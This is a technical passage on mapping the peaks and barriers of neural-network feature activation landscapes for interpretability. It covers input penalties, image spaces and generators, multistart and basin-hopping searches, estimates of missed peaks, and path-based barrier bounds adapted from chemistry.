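Without a limit on the inputs, there may be no highest peak. Hein et al. show that an input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From then on, the activation changes at a constant rate, and if that rate is positive, it grows forever. Pixel values in real images have a minimum and a maximum, so the growth stops at those limits, and the peak is an image with many pixels at one limit or the other.

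### How a penalty changes the number of peaks

The penalty ‖x‖²/(2s²), which Hill and colleagues use with σ in place of s, also stops the growth. On a piece with gradient B, the activation minus the penalty is

h(x) = B·x + a − ‖x‖²/(2s²)

The gradient of h is B − x/s², which is zero at x = s²B. Completing the square shows the shape of h:

h(x) = a + s²‖B‖²/2 − ‖x − s²B‖²/(2s²)

This is a round hill centred on s²B. The landscape contains only the part of the hill within the piece, so the top counts as a peak only if s²B is inside the piece.

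For a one-dimensional example with two pieces, let f(x) = x up to x = 2 and f(x) = 4x − 6 beyond it. The gradients are 1 and 4, so the two hills peak at x = s² and x = 4s².

| s² | Top of the hill for x ≤ 2 | Top of the hill for x > 2 | Peaks of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, inside | 1, outside | one, of height 0.125 |
| 1 | 1, inside | 4, inside | two, of heights 0.5 and 2 |
| 4 | 4, outside | 16, inside | one, of height 26 |

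At s² = 1 the pass is at the crease, x = 2, where h = 0, so the barriers are 0.5 and 2. There are two peaks when s² is between 0.5 and 2, one peak for any other value, and no peak without the penalty. So whether this feature has one preferred input or two depends on the researcher's choice of s. Researchers should repeat the map for several values of s and give little weight to a second peak that appears only in a narrow range of s.

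A peak can also lie on a crease. Let f(x) = 2x up to x = 1 and f(x) = 3 − x beyond it, with s² = 1. The tops of the two hills, at x = 2 and x = −1, both lie outside their own pieces. However, h rises until x = 1 and falls afterwards, so it has a peak of height 1.5 there. Hill and colleagues count only the points σ²B that lie inside their own pieces, so they leave out peaks like this one.

On each piece, h curves downwards in every direction, so a piece can contain at most one peak. A ReLU network with this penalty therefore has finitely many peaks and no exact ridges. A feature that responds almost equally to a continuous range of images will appear as a chain of separate peaks with low barriers between them.

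The strength of the penalty matters less in a network without added constants, the kind that *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* mostly considers. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the activation. If an image u of length 1 has activation c > 0, its best multiple is s²c times u, with height s²c²/2. Changing s therefore rescales all the peaks and passes but does not create or remove any. The peaks are the same patterns that a search at fixed length would find. In the two-piece example, the number of peaks depends on s because of the crease at x = 2, and a crease away from zero requires an added constant.

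### Five spaces of images

The choice of space has similar effects on real images.

| Space | Peaks it can create | Peaks it can hide | Peaks it can merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | noise patterns, images with pixels at their limits | none | none |
| pixels with a smoothness penalty | compromises between the feature and the penalty | those that need sharp edges or fine texture | those that differ in fine detail |
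| pixels with fixed contrast | images where the constraint stops a climb | those that need an unusual mix of coarse and fine detail | those that differ only in contrast |
| codes of a generator | images where the set of generated images bends or folds | those the generator cannot produce | those with the same closest generated image |
| natural images only | unusual photographs with no close neighbours | those missing from the collection | those whose photographs count as neighbours |

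**Raw pixel space** allows the most noise. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to strided and pooling layers, which produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

A penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, q(x) = p(x) exp(βf(x))/Z, the most probable images are the peaks of f(x) + (1/β) log p(x), so the penalty is −(1/β) log p(x). With β = 1, the penalty ‖x‖²/(2s²) corresponds to independent pixels with a standard deviation of s, which look like television static. The most probable image under that assumption has every pixel at zero, but a typical sample of 150,528 numbers has a length ‖x‖ of about 388s. Zhou's team lists this kind of mismatch between a distribution's peak and its typical samples among the biases of activation maximization.

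**Smoothness penalties** reduce static, but they also discourage real edges. Blurring the image at every step has the same effect as penalizing its high-frequency components. Many methods, including *SALVE*, also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. On average, the search then climbs the mean activation over all the altered copies. A pattern that gives an activation of 10 when exactly aligned, and 0 when shifted by one pixel in any of eight directions, has a mean of only 1.1 over those nine positions. Some penalties determine visible parts of the picture. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* penalizes the sum of the absolute pixel values to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its pictures is not evidence about the feature.

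*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which searches over images with **fixed contrast**. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which sets the wave's position. MACO keeps the strengths constant and searches over the phases, so the contrast cannot grow. Because phases are angles, the space has no outer edge. Such a constraint can create peaks. For example, 3x₁ + 4x₂ has no peak in the plane but has one on the circle of radius 1. The constraint also doesn't ensure a natural image, since strengths typical of natural images combined with random phases give something like clouds.

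### Searching through a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the code y that maximizes

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G is the generator and λ = 0.005. The gradient passes from the feature back through the image to the code, and only the code changes. Two members of the team, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained the generators in earlier work to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. Nguyen and his co-authors also kept each number in the code between 0 and three standard deviations of its values for real photographs. These limits, like λ, are part of what defines the landscape.

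The generator's training affected the results. Codes from convolutional layers typically gave repeated fragments, while codes from a fully connected layer gave coherent objects. The pictures were best for features from CaffeNet itself and worse for those from GoogLeNet and ResNet. The researchers chose the settings through a random search for the best-looking pictures, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable the image was.

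Limiting a map to generated images can both hide a peak and create new ones. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 5 − x₁² − x₂², which has a single peak of height 5 at the origin. Suppose the generator can make only the points (2 cos t, sin t), which form an ellipse around the origin. On the ellipse, f has two peaks of height 4, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two passes of height 1, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The map therefore shows two preferred inputs separated by barriers of 3, and it omits the true peak at the origin.

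The generator can add false peaks even among the images it can make. *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* (Levin, Kileel and Boumal, 2022) studies functions of the form f(G(y)) in general. If an image is a peak among the generated images, every code for it is a peak among the codes. The reverse holds for every continuous f exactly when G is open at y, meaning that small changes to y reach all the generated images close to G(y). A generator that folds back on itself breaks this condition. For example, take G(y) = y³ − 3y and f(x) = x. As y increases to −1, x rises to 2, then falls, so y = −1 is a peak among the codes. But f has no peak at x = 2, even among the generated values, because codes just above y = 2 give values just above x = 2.

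Low barriers are more reliable than high ones in such a map. The generator turns a continuous path through the codes into a continuous path through pixel space, so if the activation stays above 8 along it, the images at its ends are also connected above 8 in the space of all images. But even if every path through the codes falls to 3, a path through images that the generator cannot make may stay higher. This holds for f alone, before subtracting any penalty.

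Trying a second generator gives a partial check. For units in image networks, Wang and Ponce consistently reached higher activations with a generator of textures, whose codes have 4,096 numbers, than with a generator of objects, whose codes have 256. The texture generator also reconstructed photographs much more faithfully, so the object generator probably leaves out some of the highest peaks. Images from the two generators may look different but reflect the same preference. For one site in a monkey's brain, the generators produced a brown curved surface and a bird-like creature, and both images contained a similar curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second.

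Some newer methods use the feature's activations to help shape the code space. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model and use activations to organize the codes, so they can produce a preferred image by changing a code directly, without a separate search for each image. However, a map over such codes would partly reflect how the training had arranged them. Ordinary generators can also make maps clearer, and with less circularity, because the feature's activations don't organize their codes. Hill and colleagues found fewer accidental basins between images in code space than in pixel space.

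**Natural images only** is the strictest choice. A collection of photographs has no paths between its members, so one has to define which photographs are neighbours. A photograph is then a peak if no neighbour activates the feature more. The collection may not include the inputs that activate the feature most. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that an image optimized on a model of brain activity activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The comparison used only one photograph, but a gap that large suggests a peak well beyond ordinary pictures. Photographs also combine things that a feature may respond to separately. Nguyen and Dosovitskiy's team gives the example of a lawn mower on grass, where one cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the grass matters.

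### Measuring distance

The direction of steepest ascent gives the greatest rise for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. If brightening one pixel, x₁, raises the activation at a rate of 1, and brightening another, x₂, raises it at a rate of 2, the search changes them in the ratio 1 to 2. Replacing x₂ with z = 2x₂ reduces the second rate to 1, so the search changes x₁ and z equally, and x₂ changes only half as much as x₁. The search may then enter a different basin, so the share of random starts that reach a peak depends on the coordinates and the search as well as the feature.

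*Feature Visualization* recommends Fourier components scaled to equal energy, with the correlations between colours removed. For a generator, equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts. Wang and Ponce used exploration steps of 3.0 for the texture generator and between 0.06 and 0.4 for the object generator. When they measured responses along different directions in the object generator's codes, they used LPIPS to choose steps that changed the image by comparable amounts in each direction. LPIPS uses the activations of a trained network to measure how different two images look.

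Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two peaks are the same. If an image consists of alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting the stripes by one pixel produces the image's negative, which is as far from the original as any image of the same contrast can be.

### Copies of one pattern

The three-atom cluster in the first section has four minima. Three of these are the same straight line with a different atom in the middle, so relabelling the atoms turns any of these three into another. Ten identical atoms can be labelled in 3,628,800 ways, so a list of minima that counted every labelling separately would consist mostly of duplicates.

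Shifts play the same role for images. If a network applies the same operations at every position, shifting the image leaves the average activation of a channel unchanged. If the penalty does not change either, every peak has shifted copies of the same height. An image of 224 by 224 pixels whose edges wrap around has 50,176 shifts. But if a layer keeps only one position in 16 in each direction, the symmetry is exact only for shifts by multiples of 16, which leaves 196. Real images have borders, which make the heights of the copies slightly different. A unit at one position lacks this symmetry. If the images come from a generator that tends to produce centred objects, most of the copies may not appear.

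One can remove duplicates in three steps:

1. Group the peaks whose heights agree within a small tolerance.
2. Within each group, apply every allowed shift to one image and find the smallest distance to the other.
3. If that distance is small enough, keep one of the two and record how many copies it has.

Comparing Fourier amplitudes is a quick first test of whether two images are shifted copies of each other, because shifting an image does not change its amplitudes, just as renaming atoms does not change the set of distances between them. The test is useless with MACO, which gives all images the same amplitudes.

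Removing copies in this way creates no false peaks. The map from an image to its family of copies is open, in the terms used by Levin and colleagues, so the peaks among families correspond exactly to the peaks among images. The barrier between two families is the lowest barrier from a member of the first to any member of the second, so the search for a path should include every copy of the second peak.

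A family of copies forms one continuous ridge if the activation stays the same between each copy and the next. Turning a whole molecule gives an exact ridge, and chemists count all its orientations as one minimum. For a feature, this is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a feature adds up four stripe detectors whose preferred positions are a quarter of a cycle apart. When the stripes are at phase φ, each detector gives the cosine of its distance from φ, or zero if that is negative. The sum is |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which has four peaks of height 1.41 separated by passes of height 1, so the barrier is 29% of the peak height. Eight detectors, an eighth of a cycle apart, give eight peaks with a barrier of only about 8%. Whoever maps the landscape has to choose a barrier threshold below which the copies count as a ridge.

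### Discrete inputs

A text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Nothing lies halfway between two tokens, so there is no small step to take and no gradient to follow. *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model* defines local minima and basins without small steps or gradients, for patterns of N variables that are each −1 or 1. Two patterns are neighbours if they differ in one variable. A local minimum has a lower energy than all N of its neighbours. To find which basin a pattern belongs to, one moves repeatedly to the neighbour with the lowest energy until no neighbour has lower energy.

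A path is a series of moves between neighbours, and its difficulty is the highest energy along it. In an example from the tutorial, two minima have energies of −2.1 and −1.6 and differ in three variables. Three paths between them reach highest energies of −0.8, −1.1 and −1.2. The second path is easier than the first even though it takes five moves, so the shortest path need not be the easiest. If no path stays below −1.2, the barrier is 0.9 from the lower minimum and 0.4 from the higher one.

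For text, we reverse the sign and replace flips with token changes, so a peak is a text whose activation no single-token change can raise. A text of ten tokens from a list of 50,000 has 499,990 neighbours, so confirming one peak takes about half a million evaluations. A feature that gives 0 for most texts has a vast plateau of tied texts, which should count as a peak only if every text next to it has a lower activation.

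Suppose the list has only four tokens, "New", "York", "San" and "Diego", and a feature responds to two-token texts. It gives 10 for "New York", 8 for "San Diego", 2 for "New Diego", 1 for "San York" and 0 for everything else. Both city names are peaks. The best path between them goes through "New Diego", so the barrier is 8 from "New York" and 6 from "San Diego". If two tokens can change at once, "San Diego" is next to "New York" and is no longer a peak. For text, the measure of distance therefore determines which peaks exist. Allowing more kinds of change, such as inserting or deleting a token, adds neighbours. Among the existing texts, this can remove peaks and lower barriers but can never create peaks or raise barriers.

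## Finding the peaks and estimating how many were missed

Once the function and the space are fixed, the simplest way to list peaks is to climb from many starting points and record where each climb ends. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer call this multistart in *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part I*. Lagaris and Tsoulos (2008) use it in *Stopping rules for box-constrained stochastic global optimization* to collect all the minima of a function, not only the lowest. For a feature, with h as the activation minus any penalty, the steps are as follows.

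1. Draw a starting image at random from a stated distribution.
2. Climb h with a stated optimizer until the image passes a test for being a peak.
3. Compare the result with every stored peak, allowing for shifted copies.
4. If it is new, store the image and its height with a count of 1. Otherwise, add 1 to the count of the peak it matches.
5. Stop if the stopping rule applies. Otherwise, return to step 1.

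A computer can't distinguish two peaks that are closer together than its numerical error, so Rinnooy Kan and Timmer assume a known minimum distance between points with zero gradient. This assumption is awkward when a ReLU feature has a chain of very close peaks, because the tolerance in step 3 then determines whether the chain is listed as one peak or fifty.

### Where to start

Searches traditionally start from noise, but at a coarse scale all noise images are nearly the same grey image. If each pixel has a standard deviation of s, the average over a block of 16 by 16 pixels has a standard deviation of only s/16.

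Photographs vary much more in layout and colour, and clustering them first, as Nguyen and colleagues did, spreads the starts over different facets. But climbs from photographs will miss any peak whose basin contains no photographs. A generator can supply any number of varied starts, but only from the range of images it can produce. These starts can also be used for climbs in pixel space, where the generator affects which peaks the search reaches but not which peaks exist.

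It makes sense to run a batch from each source and keep the counts separate, because any peak that only one batch reaches is one the others missed.

### Basin-hopping

Multistart makes no use of the peaks it has already found. In 1997, Wales and Doye, in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, described a method that begins each search near the result of an earlier one. They replaced the energy of every arrangement X of the atoms with the energy of the minimum that a local search reaches from it:

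Ẽ(X) = min{E(X)}

Here "min" stands for the whole local search. The new surface has one flat step for each basin, and its lowest step corresponds to the lowest minimum of the original surface. Basin-hopping is a random walk on these steps. For a feature, the sign is reversed so that the search finds peaks, and each hop has four stages.

1. Perturb the current peak by a random displacement.
2. Climb from the perturbed image to a peak, and add it to the list if it is new.
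3. Accept the new peak with probability min(1, exp((f_new − f_old)/T)), where f_new and f_old are the heights of the two peaks, less any penalty.
4. Continue from the new peak after an acceptance, and from the old one after a rejection.

The walk always accepts a hop to a higher peak. With T = 2, it accepts a hop from height 10 to height 9 with probability 0.61, and a hop from 10 to 4 with probability 0.05.

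Wales and Doye tested the method on clusters whose atoms attract each other at a distance and repel each other when close. They set T to 0.8 times the strength of the attraction between two atoms. At each hop they moved every coordinate by a random amount up to a maximum step size, which they adjusted until the walk accepted half of its hops. The resulting maximum was 0.36 to 0.40, about a third of the distance between neighbouring atoms. For each cluster size they made five runs of 5,000 hops from random arrangements, and two runs of 200 hops from the best clusters with one atom more or fewer. They found every lowest-energy structure then known for up to 110 atoms, along with three new ones. Some of the structures turned up only in the short runs.

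Doye, in *Physical Perspectives on the Global Optimization of Atomic Clusters*, explains why the method works. On the original surface, a simulated cluster vibrates inside one basin until it reaches a pass by chance. On the staircase, it can leave across any part of the basin's border, and a move to a lower neighbour meets no barrier. The moves can also be much larger, because the local search pushes apart any atoms that land too close together.

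The shape of the landscape also affects how long the search takes. A cluster of 55 atoms has an estimated 10²¹ minima, yet basin-hopping finds the lowest in about 150 hops on average, because a single funnel leads to it. For 75 atoms, where there are two main funnels, the average is around ten million hops. *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters* cautions that the staircase does not obviously help in such cases, and traces any benefit to how it changes the time the walk spends in each region. Doye reports that for 38 atoms, the staircase lowers the barrier of 4.22 between the two funnels by only 0.68. But with the staircase, the walk still often visits the lowest structure at temperatures more than ten times higher than without it, and at those temperatures it crosses between funnels frequently.

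For images, the step size needs more care. Weak pixel noise changes little at a coarse scale, so the next climb will often return to the same peak. The acceptance rule always accepts such a return, so a step that is far too small gives an acceptance rate near 100% and finds no new peaks. How often a hop reaches a different peak is a better measure than the acceptance rate. Changes to a generator's code, to the coarse Fourier components or to one patch of the image may work better than pixel noise.

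T should be close to the typical difference in height between neighbouring peaks, which can be estimated from a few trial hops. If one feature's activations are ten times larger than another's, its T should be ten times larger as well. Computing time is also a constraint. If each climb takes as long as one of the MACO searches by Zhou's team, a single run of 5,000 hops takes almost three days.

### Peaks and unfinished climbs

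A climb that stops too early adds a false peak to the list, usually one that no other run reaches. The standard check is the size of the gradient. Wales and Doye ended each local search when the root-mean-square gradient fell below 0.01 in their units. A limit of 0.1 had seemed good enough at first, but it caused problems for clusters of more than about 60 atoms. After the searches, they refined the best structures to a gradient of 0.0001.

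The gradient test can fail for a ReLU network, because a peak may lie on a crease. In the previous section's example, h has a slope of 1 just below its peak at x = 1 and a slope of −2 just above it. With a step size of 0.1, a search from 0.95 moves to 1.055, then to about 0.85, and keeps jumping back and forth. The gradient never approaches zero, although the search is next to a real peak. One remedy is to shrink the step size repeatedly and stop when h no longer rises. The test can also make the opposite error, because an image on a plateau passes it without being a peak.

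When h is smooth, a positive eigenvalue of the Hessian means that the climb can continue. The Hessian for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 23 billion entries, but a computer can estimate its largest eigenvalue from gradients without storing the matrix. This test does not work for a ReLU network with the penalty ‖x‖²/(2s²), because h curves downwards equally in every direction throughout each piece.

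A third check, which works in all these cases, is to add a little noise to the final image, climb again, and repeat several times. If the peak is real, most of these climbs should return to the same image. If they end higher up, the first climb was unfinished. If they end at different images of equal height, the peak is probably part of a ridge.

### What the number of runs measures

The share of runs that end at a peak estimates the share of starting points in its basin, so changing the starting points can change which peak gets more runs. The made-up feature from the first section has a higher peak at x = 1 and a lower one at x = −0.8, and their basins meet at 0. With small steps, three quarters of the runs end at the higher peak if the starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 3, but three quarters end at the lower peak if they are spread evenly between −3 and 1.

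The optimizer can also change which peak a search reaches from a given start. From x = 2.5, a search with a step size of 0.5 moves to 1.75 and continues to the higher peak. With a step size of 1.9, it overshoots to −0.35 and ends at the lower peak.

Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, measured this effect for soft disks packed into a square. They followed steepest descent accurately with a differential equation solver and compared the results with those of two popular optimizers, one that uses momentum and one that estimates the curvature. With 64 or more disks (at least 126 coordinates), the optimizers almost never reached the same minimum as steepest descent. With 128 disks, neither optimizer reached the solver's minimum from any of the 640,000 starting points tested on a grid.

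The optimizers still ended at real minima, so a list of minima from them is valid even if they don't reach each minimum as often as steepest descent would. They also seemed to make large basins larger and small ones smaller, which would make rare minima harder to find. Adam, a common optimizer for feature visualization, uses momentum too, so its counts may differ from those of plain gradient ascent.

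It might seem safer to measure a basin directly, by disturbing a peak and checking whether the search returns. Groisman (2026), in *The Tentacles Landscape*, proves that this can miss nearly all of a basin. The proof concerns networks of oscillators, not image features. In these networks, n oscillators form a ring and each one responds to its two neighbours. In each stable state the phase advances steadily around the ring, making q full turns in total. For large n and moderate q, the share of random starts that lead to state q is approximately

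√(6/(πn)) · exp(−6q²/n)

With n = 200, this gives 9.8% for q = 0, about 0.5% for q = 10, and roughly 6 in 10 million for q = 20. All 199 states from q = −99 to q = 99 are stable, but random starts will almost never reach most of them.

Groisman describes the basin around the q = 0 state as an octopus, with almost all of its volume in long tentacles. Again with n = 200, the largest ball that fits inside this basin has a radius of 2.2, while a typical starting point in the basin is about 26 away from the state. A straight line from the state to a random point crosses around 50 basin borders. If image features have basins like this, estimates of their size from small disturbances will be far too low, and a few images along a line between two peaks will not show which basins lie between them.

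A peak with a large basin is not necessarily high. Wales and Doye made 100 basin-hopping runs for 75 atoms. Four reached the best structure, with an energy of −397.49, and the rest ended at one with −396.28. Ranking the structures by how many runs reached them would put the worse one far ahead.

The counts also don't show how important a peak is on natural images, even when the climbs start from photographs, because a climb ends at some peak even if its starting photograph barely activates the feature. For example, 60% of photographs could lead to a dog peak even if fewer than 60% contain dogs or activate the feature. Finding out how often a feature responds to something requires measuring its activation on the photographs themselves.

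### Estimating what the search missed

If a basin holds a share p of the starts, K independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. For a basin with 1% of the starts, 200 runs all miss it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so if there are twenty such basins, the search will miss two or three of them on average. Finding a particular basin of this size with 95% probability takes 299 runs, and finding one with 0.1% of the starts takes about 3,000.

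In practice, nobody knows the sizes of the missing basins. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the counts instead. It estimates the chance that the next run will find a new peak as

(number of peaks seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

This is because any run can be treated as the latest, with the others as the search so far. That run found a new peak only if its peak has a count of 1. The share of such runs therefore estimates the chance that one more run will find a new peak. If 4 peaks have a count of 1 after 200 runs, the estimate is 4/200, or 2%.

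This figure is quite uncertain. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/n for n runs. For 200 runs, that is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution of basin sizes. The chance that the unseen share exceeds its average by at least ε is at most exp(−ε²n). For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.135 after 200 runs and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ after 2,000.

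When no peak has a count of 1, the estimate is zero, and *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) explains that the usual confidence interval also shrinks to zero. But 200 runs will still miss a basin with 1.5% of the starts about one time in twenty. More runs don't guarantee a good relative estimate either. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee one without assumptions about the distribution.

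False peaks also distort the estimate. If ten of the 200 climbs were unfinished and each ended at what looked like a separate peak, the estimate would rise from 4/200 to 14/200. The runs must also be independent draws from one distribution, so the formula does not apply to successive hops of a basin-hopping walk.

The chance of finding a new peak is different from the number of peaks still missing, since one basin or a thousand could share the same 2%. To estimate the number, ecologists use a formula by Good and Toulmin, which *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) discusses. If Φ₁ peaks have a count of 1, Φ₂ have a count of 2, and so on, then t times as many further runs should find this many new peaks:

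tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

Suppose that four peaks have a count of 1, three have a count of 2, one has a count of 3, and the rest have counts high enough to ignore here. Another 200 runs should find 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 new peaks. For 600 more runs, t = 3 and the prediction is 12 − 27 + 27 = 12, but one more peak with a count of 3 would raise it to 39. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that the formula is close to the best possible up to t = 1. Smoothed versions work for larger t, but *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021) gives a limit on t of the order of log n, which is about 5 for 200 runs. We therefore cannot use 200 runs to predict how many peaks a million runs would find.

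### When to stop

Rinnooy Kan and Timmer present a Bayesian estimate of the total number of minima. It assumes that, before the search, every possible number of minima is equally likely, and so is every way of dividing the space among them. If N runs have found w minima, the expected total is w(N − 1)/(N − w − 2), and the expected share of the space belonging to minima not yet found is w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1)). For example, if 200 runs have found 20 minima, the expected total is 22.4 and the expected share not yet found is 1.1%.

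One stopping rule ends the search when the expected total number of minima is at most 0.5 above the number found, w. Rearranging the formula shows that this requires at least 2w² + 3w + 2 runs, which is 862 for 20 minima and about two million for 1,000.

Lagaris and Tsoulos compared this rule with several others, including their own "double-box" rule, which draws points from a box with twice the volume of the search space and keeps those that land inside the space. Half of the points should land inside, and the variance of the measured share falls as the search goes on. The search stops when this variance has halved since the last new minimum. The variance depends on how long the search has run, not on the function, so the search must roughly double in length without finding a new minimum before it stops. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

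| Test function | Minima that exist | Bayesian rule: found (evaluations) | Double-box rule: found (evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| irregular, 3 variables | 30 | 13 (4,200) | 29 (303,000) |
| irregular, 4 variables | 100 | 12 (7,800) | 95 (8.6 million) |
| regular, 7 variables | 128 | 128 (1.4 million) | 128 (118,000) |

The Bayesian rule stopped far too early on the irregular functions and continued longer than necessary on the regular one. This is probably due to its assumption about basin sizes, which makes very small basins too rare. The same problem could arise for image features. In the soft-disk packings, Suryadevara and colleagues found evidence that the logarithms of basin sizes follow a bell curve, which means that a few basins are enormous and many are tiny.

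Even expert searches can stop too soon. Researchers had used several powerful methods to look for the lowest-energy structure of 98 atoms before Leary reported a better one, with an energy of −543.665 instead of −543.643, in *New Tetrahedral Global Minimum for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones Cluster*. Doye writes that the earlier methods could have found it if they had run for longer. He recommends several runs from random starts over one long run, because agreement between them gives at least a rough sign of success. For clusters with several funnels, Leary found that restarting a stuck run worked better than waiting for it to escape.

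### Too many peaks to list

The number of minima can grow very fast. Ballard and colleagues found 162 minima in the training loss of a network with three hidden units and 19,045 with six. For a cluster of 147 atoms, Wales and Doye mention an estimate of 10⁶⁰ minima, but add that fitting a different curve to the same data gives 10²⁵⁹.

The regular function in the table shows one way this happens. It is a sum of seven identical terms, each with its own variable and two minima. Every combination of these minima is a minimum of the sum, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The average activation of a channel could behave similarly. Suppose the channel has 196 positions whose receptive fields do not overlap, and each position responds to either a red pepper or a green one. The average would then have 2¹⁹⁶ peaks, or about 10⁵⁹, although the channel has only two preferred patterns. Real receptive fields overlap,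 which restricts the combinations. Mapping a unit at a single position avoids most of this problem.

When 200 runs end at 200 different peaks, the Good–Turing estimate is 1 and the list is incomplete. The lack of repeats still gives a lower bound on the number of peaks. If there were M basins of equal size, the chance of no repeats would be about exp(−19,900/M), which is below 5% unless M is greater than about 6,600. Unequal sizes make repeats more likely, so with 95% confidence there are at least about 6,600 peaks.

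Removing shifted copies shortens the list of peaks. A generator with a shorter code or a stronger penalty may shorten it too, but would also change the landscape. Ballard and colleagues report that a stronger penalty on the weights left fewer minima in the training loss. Another option is to list only peaks above a chosen height, such as 80% of the highest one found, since low peaks matter less for learning what a feature responds to most strongly.

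It may be enough to count groups of peaks instead of individual ones, as Hill and colleagues do with a method called Attraction-Diffusion. Suppose the 200 peaks fall into five groups of at least ten, separated by high barriers. The estimated chance that the next run finds a new peak is still 1, but the estimated chance that it finds a new group is 0. The search could have missed a sixth group, but probably not if more than about 1.5% of starts lead to it. Sorting the peaks into groups requires measuring the barriers between peaks.

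## Measuring the barriers between peaks

Let A and C be two peaks, and let h be the activation minus any penalty. Every continuous path from A to C has a lowest point. The height of the pass is the greatest value that this lowest point can have:

P(A, C) = max over paths γ from A to C of [ min of h(x) over the points x on γ ]

The barrier from A is h(A) − P(A, C). A search can't check every path, so it gives only an upper bound on the barrier. Suppose A has height 10 and C has height 9, and a search finds a path that never falls below 4. The pass is at least 4, so the barrier from A is at most 6. If another search finds a path that never falls below 7, the barrier is at most 3. It is also at least 1, because no path that ends at C can stay above 9. Finding one good path can therefore prove that a barrier is low, but failing to find one, even after many searches, doesn't prove that the barrier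 is high.

Even this bound requires knowing the lowest point of the path, which may lie between the points where h is evaluated. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017), which looked for paths between trained networks, reports that points halfway between neighbouring points of a path had much higher loss than the points themselves. If h never changes faster than L per unit of distance, and the samples are a distance d apart, h can fall at most Ld/2 below the lowest sample. For a ReLU network, the lowest point on a straight segment can be found exactly. The activation is linear between creases, and subtracting the penalty ‖x‖²/(2s²) makes h concave there, so the lowest point must be at a crease or an end of the segment. However, in a large network the segment may cross a great many creases.

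Paths can also be joined. A path from A to C followed by one from C to D is a path from A to D, so

P(A, D) ≥ min(P(A, C), P(C, D))

With 20 peaks, 19 well-chosen paths give bounds for all 190 pairs. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used the same rule for the training loss, with the sign reversed, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They linked one minimum to all the others, then repeatedly removed the worst link and looked for a better one between the two groups of minima it had connected.

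### Straight lines and bent lines

The path that takes the least compute is the straight line (1 − α)A + αC, with α running from 0 to 1. For images, this is a cross-fade, and its midpoint looks like a double exposure. If the two images are unrelated and have equal contrast, the midpoint has only about 71% of that contrast, which alone may lower the activation. Rescaling each mixture to the original contrast removes this effect.

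A straight line can greatly overestimate a barrier. In the ring-shaped landscape described earlier, the activation is f = 1 − (r − 1)², where r is the distance from the origin, so f = 1 everywhere on the circle r = 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses the origin, where f = 0, and so gives an upper bound of 1 on the barrier. The true barrier is 0, because a path between the two points can follow the circle.

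Bending the line at its lowest point improves the bound. The search moves this point uphill, but only at right angles to the line, so it can't slide to one of the ends. On the ring, moving the point slightly off the origin and then uphill leads to (0, 1). The two segments from there to the ends never fall below 0.914, which lowers the bound to 0.086. Bending each segment in the same way lowers the bound to 0.006.

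### Searching from one peak

Chemists can also look for a pass without knowing where it leads. They start near one minimum and follow the softest direction, in which the energy curves upwards least. For a feature, this is the direction in which h curves downwards least. *Enhanced Climbing Image Nudged Elastic Band method with Hessian Eigenmode Alignment* (Goswami, Gunde and Jónsson, 2026) describes a widely used version of this search, the dimer method, which can also be applied to h.

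1. Move a small distance away from the peak.
2. Place two copies of the point close together on either side of it, and rotate the pair until the line between them lies along the softest direction n.
3. Compute the gradient g and move along g − 2(g·n)n, which goes downhill along n and uphill in every other direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gradient is close to zero.
5. Climb from both sides of the pass to find out which peaks it connects.

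The function h(x, y) = 1 − (x² − 1)² − 5y² has peaks of height 1 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Near the first peak, x is the softest direction. At (0.9, 0.1) the gradient is (0.68, −1), and because x is the softest direction there, the method reverses the first component to get (−0.68, −1). With a step size of 0.05, the point moves to about (0.87, 0.05), which is further from the peak but closer to the line y = 0. It eventually reaches the pass at (0, 0), where h = 0.

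The rotation needs only gradients at the two copies, whereas computing the full Hessian for a 224-by-224 colour image by finite differences would take about 150,000 gradients at every step. But the search can find a pass that leads somewhere irrelevant, or one already on the list. Goswami and colleagues also show that if n is more than 45° from the true softest direction, the reversed gradient can push the point away from the pass. This problem is probably worse for images because they have many directions in which the activation hardly changes. For the average of a channel, moving in the softest direction may only shift the pattern sideways.

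### Elastic bands

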